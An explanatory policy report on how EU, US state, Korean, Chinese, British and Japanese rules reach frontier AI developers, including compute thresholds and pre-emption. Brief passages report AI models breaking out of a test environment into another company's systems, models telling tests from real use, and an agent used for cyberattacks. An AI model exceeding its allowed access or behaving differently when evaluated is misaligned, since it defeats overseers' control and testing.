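# Can National AI Regulation Reach Frontier-Model Risks? Cross-Border Enforcement, Compute Thresholds and Voluntary Commitments Compared

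## Frontier models, their developers and what it takes for a law to reach them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies build such models, almost all of them in the United States or China, and people use them nearly everywhere. Governments that want to limit the dangers have relied mostly on national law (which here includes European Union law, since it also binds a territory) and on promises from the companies. But a state can usually enforce its laws only against people and property within its borders, and for every state except the United States and China, the people who decide how frontier models behave are mostly abroad.

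### What a frontier model is

Developers train these models by running very large quantities of text, images and other data through a neural network, a program built from layers of simple connected units. An algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the output is wrong. The adjusted strengths are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models and hardware, estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (a 2 followed by 25 zeros). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with guidance from more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch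 at hundreds of millions of dollars.

A general-purpose model can do many unrelated things, such as write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats frontier models as the subset of these models at or near the state of the art.

There is no settled definition of a frontier model. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several competing definitions, including one from the 2024 AI Seoul Summit's safety commitments, which covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. In an early discussion of how to regulate frontier AI, Toner and Fist pointed out that "frontier" can mean either models at the cutting edge, a group that changes every few months, or any model above some level of danger. A model that was above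 that level in 2023 still counts as frontier in the second sense, though it is no longer at the cutting edge.

A legislator has to pick one definition, and it has to be one that a company can check in advance. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a largely Chinese group of contributors, defines the frontier by capability alone and sets no compute threshold. That suits a survey of risks but would be awkward in a statute, because a developer could not be sure before training whether the law applied. This makes compute an attractive measure. Toner and Fist noted that, for a given type of model, more training compute goes with more capability, that outsiders can define and verify the quantity fairly easily, and that a high threshold exempts small developers without further drafting. They doubted that compute would be enough by itself in the long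 run, since new methods may get more capability out of less compute.

### Who builds them, and where

From 2023 to December 2025, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index came from a US developer. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The US lead can look smaller when measured in scores rather than time. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put it at 2.7% in March 2026.

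The same two countries lead in wider counts. In Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, the United States accounts for 50 of the 95 notable models of 2025, China for 30 and South Korea for 5. "Notable" is a looser category than "frontier", and a much-cited paper can be enough to qualify. Companies working without academic partners produced 87 of the 95 models, led by OpenAI with 19, Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. Epoch AI has counted 45 large-scale models from the European Union and 42 from the United Kingdom. But the best-known developers outside the United States and China, Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada, fall short of the frontier on estimated compute, according to Schwab and colleagues.

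Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The five developers with the most computing power in 2025 and 2026 were probably OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, all American companies or parts of one, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's largest AI developers* (2026).

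The frontier-model industry is not very concentrated by the usual standards of competition law. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index that American antitrust agencies use, on which a score above 1,800 marks a highly concentrated market and 10,000 a monopoly. The use of frontier models scored about 1,150 because customers are spread across a dozen providers. For a regulator, though, the number of companies matters less than the number of governments with power over them, and a dozen providers may be subject to only two governments.

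A developer's home government is the government of the country where the developer is based. A host market is any other jurisdiction where people use its model. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls the two groups producer states and dependent states, which captures the imbalance between them but makes the roles sound fixed. The roles vary with the developer. For example, the United States is home to OpenAI and a host market for Alibaba.

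### The risks in question

The concern here is rarer and larger harms. AI also causes bias, job losses and much online deception, but these do not depend on the most advanced models, so laws aimed at the frontier would do little about them.

One risk is that models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Models can already provide details about pathogens and give expert-level laboratory instructions. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new releases in 2025 because the developers' tests could not rule out meaningful help to a novice. It is hard to judge how much the need for materials, equipment and skilled people still protects the public.

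The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to target about thirty organisations. According to figures cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded and the operators had to check its output for invented results. By July 2026, in a British and American government test on a simulated company network, the strongest models completed the whole attack in six or seven out of ten attempts. The testers had switched off the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers.

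The third risk is that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, act outside their instructions. In July 2026 several OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the models were pursuing their assigned task and that the people in charge had failed to enforce its limits, and they reject the description in much of the press that the models had gone rogue. If they are right, the useful legal duty concerns how developers run tests, and a rule about what they may sell would not address the problem. Either way, the episode was less serious than what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence from before December 2025, they judged that systems were not yet capable of this.

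In all of these cases, the developer's choices shape the danger before any foreign regulator encounters the model. Schwab and colleagues observe that a capability that emerges in training passes to every product built on the model. The harm may occur wherever the model is available.

### One model, from training to use abroad

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading ones. The developer may not own any of the chips it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI, and a company with headquarters in one country may put its data centres in another, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes. A law can therefore target the hardware without regulating the developer directly, by forbidding chip exports or requiring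 cloud companies to find out who their largest customers are and what they are training. Toner and Fist favoured light requirements for cloud companies but warned that heavy ones would push developers towards scattered or less advanced chips, which are harder to monitor.

A law can also apply to the developer itself. It can require the developer to test the model for dangerous capabilities, protect the weights against theft, or publish a frontier safety framework, in which the developer states what it tests for and what it will do if it finds it. California and the United States have more of the company's managers, offices and bank accounts within their territory than any other jurisdiction does.

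Once training ends, or even before, the company's own engineers use the model to write code and run experiments, which is called internal deployment. A law whose duties begin with a sale does not apply at this stage because there is no customer yet. The July 2026 break-in happened during a developer's own evaluation, which is why Woodward and Rogoyski think regulators focus too much on the terms of public release and too little on how companies run their models.

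Release gives a host market its first real opening to regulate a model. In the most common form of release, the model stays on servers that the developer controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025, of which 45 were released this way. The developer can then monitor customers, refuse some of them, and withdraw the model, and a foreign government can set conditions for letting the company sell. With an open-weight model, by contrast, the developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download and run. Nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

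Finally, someone abroad uses the model. A bank in Nairobi might build a customer service tool on it, while a criminal in another country uses the same model to look for security flaws in the bank's software. Kenya has full power over the bank but perhaps none over the criminal. Most states have nevertheless written their rules for this last stage. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, prohibitions address what a person does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do.

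### Making a rule and making it stick

Lawyers distinguish jurisdiction to prescribe, the power to make a rule for someone, from jurisdiction to enforce, the power to compel obedience. Suppose a small company on another continent sells a toy through its website to a family in Portugal. Portugal has jurisdiction to prescribe, so it can apply its safety law to the sale, because the company is selling to people in Portugal. The consumer authority finds that the toy is dangerous and fines the company €50,000, but the company has no office, staff, stock or bank account in the country and ignores the letter. Portugal lacks jurisdiction to enforce the fine abroad, so its officials cannot go to the company's premises and take the money. Foreign courts generally do not collect another state's fines unless a treaty or their own law requires them to.

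The authority can still have customs officers stop the parcels or order local payment firms to cut the seller off. These measures apply to people inside Portugal, and they also have drawbacks for Portuguese buyers.

A law with extraterritorial reach, meaning that it applies to people or conduct outside the state that made it, may thus be valid but have little effect. Frontier developers are mostly easier to reach than the toy seller. One with paying customers in a host market has revenue to lose there, and may have a subsidiary that the authorities can search or fine. But a developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing there is in much the same position as the toy seller. A host market can license sales on its own territory and tax what a company earns there, though it cannot license a training run abroad. Schwab and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they describe host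 markets as governing companies that they "cannot license or tax".

### Five tests of reach

Whether a national rule reaches a risk from a frontier model depends on five questions.

1. Does the rule cover the model? It may select models by compute, by capability or by their presence on the market, and a dangerous model can fall outside any of these.

2. Does its duty address the risk? An obligation to label artificial pictures may bind a frontier developer and still do nothing about a model that can break into a power company.

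3. Can the regulator see what happens? Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, by the count of Stanford HAI. Tests are a weaker window than they were, since models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

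4. Can it compel a change? Here the distinction between prescribing and enforcing does its work. A fine that a company pays without altering the model does not count.

5. Can it do so before the harm? A penalty three years after an attack may deter the next developer, but it comes too late for the victims. With open weights the chance to prevent harm may end on the day of publication.

The answers are specific to one rule and one risk, and a single "no" is enough to leave the risk out of reach. A host market might have a well-drafted duty to test for cyber capabilities, backed by a large fine, and still fail on the third question because the dangerous work took place inside a foreign company months before anything was on sale. Some answers are also matters of degree, since regulators may see only a little of the work or see it late.

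### Three approaches, usually in combination

Cross-border enforcement means applying one jurisdiction's law to a developer based in another and trying to make the developer comply through demands for information, fines or exclusion from the market. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies to a model. A voluntary commitment is a developer's public promise about its own conduct.

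Compute thresholds, cross-border enforcement and voluntary commitments do different jobs, though people often debate them as alternatives. A threshold only determines what a law covers, and obliges nobody to do anything until a law attaches a duty to it. Enforcement compels developers to meet that duty, but achieves little if the duty is the wrong one. A company can make a voluntary commitment that applies in every country at once, including during internal deployment, where foreign law is weakest, but it can also withdraw that commitment.

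Most regimes combine these approaches. The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold to presume which models carry systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. It places binding duties on those models' developers, wherever they are based, and lets them show compliance through a voluntary code of practice. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, most of them under no legal obligation, and Bengio and colleagues found a small number of jurisdictions beginning to turn such practices into law.

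## How governments have built their rules for advanced AI

Governments that regulate frontier developers ask them for much the same things. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six US state bills with the EU's code of practice, the Seoul summit commitments and a proposal from Anthropic, as they stood in June 2026. Under all nine, a developer would write a safety framework, publish it, assess its models for dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks it finds. They differ on which models and harms to cover, and on whether anyone outside the company should check the work. Other governments, including China's and Japan's, apply their rules to companies that offer a service or sell to the state.

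| Regime | Whom it binds | What triggers the duty | Main duties | Who checks, and the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic tier | Providers of GPAI models | Placing a model on the EU market | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content | European AI Office; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | Providers of the most capable GPAI models | High-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | The basic duties, plus model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | As above |
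| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, chiefly those with annual revenue above $500 million | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | As in California | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | State financial regulator and attorney general; up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
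| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Developing a frontier model | Similar to California, plus a compulsory outside evaluation | Independent evaluators |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers, and companies that build services on their models | 10²⁶ FLOP, cutting-edge technology and a serious potential impact, all together | Assess and reduce risks; run a risk-management system; submit the results | Ministry of Science and ICT; up to 30 million won for ignoring a corrective order |
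| China's generative AI rules | Providers of services to the public in mainland China | Offering a service to the public | Security assessment, filing, content controls, labels | Cyberspace Administration of China; orders to correct or suspend a service |
| United Kingdom | No frontier developer | None | None; companies may submit models for testing | AI Security Institute tests; no penalty |
| Japan's procurement guideline | Suppliers to the government | A public purchase of generative AI | Conformity assessment and testing | The purchasing ministry; loss of the sale |

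### Europe and Korea: duties that depend on the model

The basic tier of the EU's AI Act mainly helps businesses that build on a model and people whose work went into its training data. It does little about a model that could help someone make a weapon. The systemic-risk tier addresses such dangers by requiring providers to evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to reduce the risks they find. A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that it is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. CSIS concluded that the European regime covers more models and more harms than any US state law. The state bills focus on events that kill more than 50 or 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

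Most of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025, but following the Code does not create a legal presumption that a developer complies. Schwab and colleagues point out that only a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, creates this presumption. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to everyone. The Code therefore applies only to companies that signed it, although its rules for frontier models are the most detailed in any of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied. Companies that did not sign still have the Act's duties, but they have more room to argue about what those duties require. The Act also lets developers do their own testing and does not require an outside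 evaluator.

South Korea is the only other jurisdiction of the twenty where a binding duty depends on a property of the model. Its AI Basic Act and implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. The act defines "high-impact" AI by its use and "high-performance" AI by properties of the model. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists high-impact fields such as energy supply, medical devices and decisions about jobs and loans. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall under both categories.

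Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the threshold for high-performance AI at 10²⁶ FLOP. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* explains that a system must also use cutting-edge technology and pose a risk that could significantly affect people's safety and fundamental rights. A developer whose system meets the compute threshold can therefore still dispute coverage on either of the other two criteria.

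Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves on what Korea requires. They write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but later count Article 30 of the Korean act as such a duty and credit Korea with binding "assessment and evaluation duties". The act supports the abstract, at least if evaluation means testing a model. Article 30 covers verification and certification, which are voluntary, and companies that offer high-impact AI are expected only to make an effort to obtain them.

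Article 32 sets the binding duty for the largest models. As Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* summarises it, operators must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the minister. The article names no test that a model must undergo, so a company could argue that assessing risk on paper was enough. But it would be hard to assess a frontier model properly without testing it, and the ministry might insist on tests in practice. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, appears only among the good practices in the ministry's guidelines. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* ranks these guidelines last, below the act, the decree and the ministry's notices. Nobody on the mapping team had a working knowledge of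 Korean, and the team used AI-assisted translation with expert checks, which may explain the inconsistency.

Korea's sanctions are also light. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and a company that fails to comply with Article 32 risks it only after ignoring a corrective order. The ministry can open an investigation, and the act requires foreign companies to appoint a domestic agent if they meet thresholds based on revenue and user numbers in Korea. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a US think tank that generally favours light regulation, argues for dropping those thresholds so that oversight would depend only on the system's impact.

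### California, New York and Illinois: making companies keep their word

SB 53, which California passed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company's framework promises to test every new model for help with dangerous pathogens before release, and the company skips the test, the state attorney general can sue. A company that promised only a poor test and ran it would not be in breach. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

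The law makes a company's voluntary promises enforceable but lets the company decide most of what they contain. This helps because a developer under commercial pressure can no longer quietly abandon its own procedures. But the maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the main duties, so it is unlikely to determine whether a large developer delays a release. Publicity and the risk of repeated violations probably matter more.

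California had considered a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have put obligations on developers, computing providers and auditors, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes the shutdown requirement. CSIS observes that states have passed the bills that resemble existing industry practice and dropped the more demanding ones.

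The first version of New York's RAISE Act required third-party evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, then cut it from the final text. Developers in both states need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, which makes it the strictest of the three. A Michigan bill with a similar requirement was still far from approval in mid-2026.

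California's SB 53 protects employees who raise concerns, but New York's RAISE Act does not, according to CSIS's comparison. The omission matters because a framework's weak point is that the company may not follow what it publishes, and its employees are often the first to notice when it doesn't.

### The dispute over federal pre-emption

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, so the three state laws are the only US statutes written for that purpose. Their future depends on whether Congress pre-empts them by passing a federal law that displaces state law on the same subject, as the Trump administration wants. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

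President Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order cannot itself cancel a state law, so the order put pressure on states but did not change what developers must do. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard. It argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

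On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, describes binding duties for companies that have trained a frontier model and earn at least $500 million a year, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In return, the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though states could still have regulated how people use AI.

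Separating development from use in this way would have preempted most of what the states had just enacted for frontier models. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), DLA Piper read the wording as broad enough to override all three frontier laws. Trahan's office instead called them "federalized" and listed a California law on disclosing training data among the others that would be preempted, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

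The two members later split the draft into separate bills so that each could go to the right committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the science committee approved its share in July but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the two members introduced on 23 July. The bill would require developers training models above 10²⁶ FLOP to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. It would also bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting.

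The FRONTIER Act would have been stricter than California on outside review, which it would have made compulsory nationwide and California does not require. But its pre-emption of state rules would have stopped any state from going further if the federal rules proved too weak. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but argued that Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

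After Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026, Trahan began to rewrite the bill. On 19 November she published an outline that replaces the bar on new state duties with a federal floor, under which any state law that protects people more than the federal one would survive. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. At the start of December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan had not released the full text.

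Supporters of pre-emption say that different rules in fifty states will cost companies money and help China catch up. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the association's own assumptions. It also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, but those figures cover AI legislation of every kind. Only three states have frontier laws, and these are closely related, with much more in common than one would guess from the trade group's count. They might still conflict one day and force a developer to run separate compliance systems.

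The case against federal pre-emption of state AI laws is mostly about speed. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, argued that states have acted as a backstop while Congress stalled. At a debate on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also reports a compromise from Alan Butler, a privacy advocate, who suggested that Congress could match the strongest state protections and leave the courts to settle direct conflicts. Industry would in practice get a common standard, but states could still exceed it. Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, said at the same debate that pre-emption was not an objective in itself and that companies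 wanted one harmonised approach.

A federal floor may still be hard to pass. The new Democratic majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto, and the White House wants to pre-empt existing as well as future state laws. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again. The state laws remain in place in the meantime.

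### China: control at the point of service

China's binding rules apply once a company offers a service to the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, exclude organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion, which in practice include most chatbots, must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The filing works much like a licence because the regulator can delay the launch.

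Technical guidance from 2024 explains how to do the assessment. Among other checks, a provider tests the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The questions cover political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringement of personal rights. Since September 2025, separate rules have required providers to label synthetic text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

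This gives Chinese regulators a power over public launches that no other government in the table has. But the tests are designed to find unacceptable answers, and a model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses weapons and loss of control but is not binding.

### Britain and Japan: testing and purchasing without a frontier law

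The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has expertise that most regulators lack. It tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, attacks their safeguards and studies how much a model adds to what a person could already do. But it sees only the models that companies choose to submit, has no statutory mandate and cannot compel a developer to change anything. Schwab and colleagues found twelve binding British provisions relevant to general-purpose AI, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none of them puts a duty on a model's developer.

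Under this arrangement, a developer may share more with the institute, as a technical partner, than it would with an authority that can fine it, and the institute can change its tests without waiting for Parliament. The arrangement works as long as companies see a benefit in cooperating. A company that gets a troubling result when a competitor is about to release a model has less reason to cooperate, and the institute cannot compel it to.

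Japan relies on guidance, some of which has practical force because the government is a customer. Its 2026 guideline on buying generative AI requires suppliers to complete check sheets covering conformity and testing. Officials verify a system before release and again after a major model update. A company that sells nothing to the government can ignore these requirements, although a Japanese expert told the mapping team that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert cited the security screening of telecommunications suppliers, where the guidance named no company but everyone knew which one was meant. This informal pressure presumably works best on companies with a long-term relationship with the ministry, which a developer in San Francisco may not have.

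### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Like Britain and Japan, many governments have been active on AI but have placed little binding law on developers. To measure this pattern, Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They looked for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They split 101 documents into individual provisions and recorded each provision's legal force. They also recorded an absence when a completed search found nothing in an area. The dataset contains 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences.

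An AI model proposed most of the entries, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the results for each jurisdiction. The team left out defence, court decisions and voluntary commitments by companies. It also built its categories partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them best.

Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. More than half of those are from the EU, which has 26, and Brazil, which has 18. The total overstates how much law applies to developers, because Brazil's binding rules mostly concern courts, elections and crime. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding, and the authors count two that apply to the model's developer: one in the EU and Korea's Article 30. The text of Article 30 indicates that it is voluntary, which would leave only the EU provision.

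The paper reports that ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own, but it names only nine: France, Germany, Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria and South Africa. The tenth is probably the United Arab Emirates, whose only binding provisions come from a financial free zone in Dubai. France and Germany are on the list only technically, because the EU's AI Act applies there directly. So no binding rule on general-purpose AI applies in seven of the jurisdictions, or eight if the free zone does not count.

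Enforcement powers are even rarer. Four of the 31 public bodies that governments created specifically for AI have them: the European AI Office, two authorities in the Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill. Older institutions fill part of the gap for the companies they already supervise. For example, a bank in the Emirates risks losing its licence if it ignores the central bank's guidance on AI. Nearly half of all 144 bodies in the dataset have some enforcement power.

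The World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries reached a similar conclusion. Most had made reasonable progress in setting up institutions but were weaker on technical evaluation, verification and compliance. Both studies rely on public documents, so neither can show how regulators behave in private. Japan also shows that a rule's actual influence can differ from its formal legal force.

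These governments have not necessarily failed by placing few binding duties on developers. Anton Leicht, a critic whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that countries without a frontier developer have little hope of constraining frontier development and should concentrate on how people and companies use AI. The mapping suggests that most already do. This focus makes sense for risks that a bank, a hospital or an online platform can control.

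Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted bills that would go further by requiring developers to assess risks and evaluate their models. None had passed by the end of July 2026. Chile's had been before its legislature since 2024, and two Chilean experts expected it not to advance in its current form.

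## Compute thresholds and the models they select

The European Union, California and South Korea all use training compute to decide which models their strictest AI rules cover. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ FLOP in California and South Korea. If a threshold is too high or too low, or if compute stops being a good guide to danger, even well-written rules will apply to the wrong models.

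### Why lawmakers chose compute

A law on dangerous models would ideally select them by their capabilities, but these are hard to specify. The European Commission concluded in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that it could not draw up a precise list of the capabilities that make a model general-purpose, so it used compute instead. Compute combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy and has said that its approach may change.

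The main advantage of using compute as a threshold is that developers can estimate it before a model exists. A company has to reserve chips before a large training run, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will take. Nobody can test a model for dangerous capabilities that early.

Compute also tracks capability and spares small developers, as Toner and Fist noted. In the findings of SB 53, California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). When the state's Department of Technology recommends new definitions under the law, it must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, because developers often don't disclose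 how much they use.

### How to estimate a model's training compute

For most large language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters used to process each token, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, occur when the model processes the token, and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to correct the parameters. The European Commission gives the same formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

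Llama 3.1 405B from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek are useful examples because their developers published the necessary figures. Both date from 2024 and are here only for the arithmetic, since newer models have long overtaken them. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

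DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network. About 37 billion parameters are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

N counts only active parameters. Using all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

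A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 hours of chip time on a processor that can perform 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, the total is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A regulator with access to a company's chip records could use this method to check an estimate the company made with the formula.

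The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. For Llama 3.1 405B, a 30% error in either direction gives a range of about 2.7 to 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is entirely above the European threshold and below the other two.

Deciding which compute to count is harder. The Commission's general rule is that developers should include all compute that adds to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and the generation of private synthetic data (training material that a model has written). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. Safety evaluations do not count, since they do not make the model more capable. SB 53 likewise adds any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good answers) to the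 compute of the original training run.

### The three legal triggers

EU law presumes that a model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities", which places it in the systemic-risk tier (European Commission, *Article 51*, text current to 27 July 2026). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. The Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before the main training run starts, so it may learn about a model months before anyone can use it.

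A developer can argue in its notification that its model poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. It might submit actual or forecast test scores to show that the model is well behind the best models. It cannot cite its safeguards, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. The duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

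The law defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission therefore expects the standard to rise over time, while the compute threshold stays at 10²⁵ until the Commission amends it. As the standard rises, developers of older models can more easily rebut the presumption. By late 2026, Meta would have a strong case that Llama 3.1 405B was no longer among the most advanced models, even though training it took nearly four times the threshold amount of compute. Meta also has time to prepare, because developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

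The Commission can designate a model below the threshold only if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The criteria in *Annex 13*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data and the compute. DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is above the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission uses as a rough test for GPAI models, so the basic tier applies. It would enter the systemic-risk tier only if the Commission designated it. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

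Under the Act, a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than most businesses use to adapt a model.

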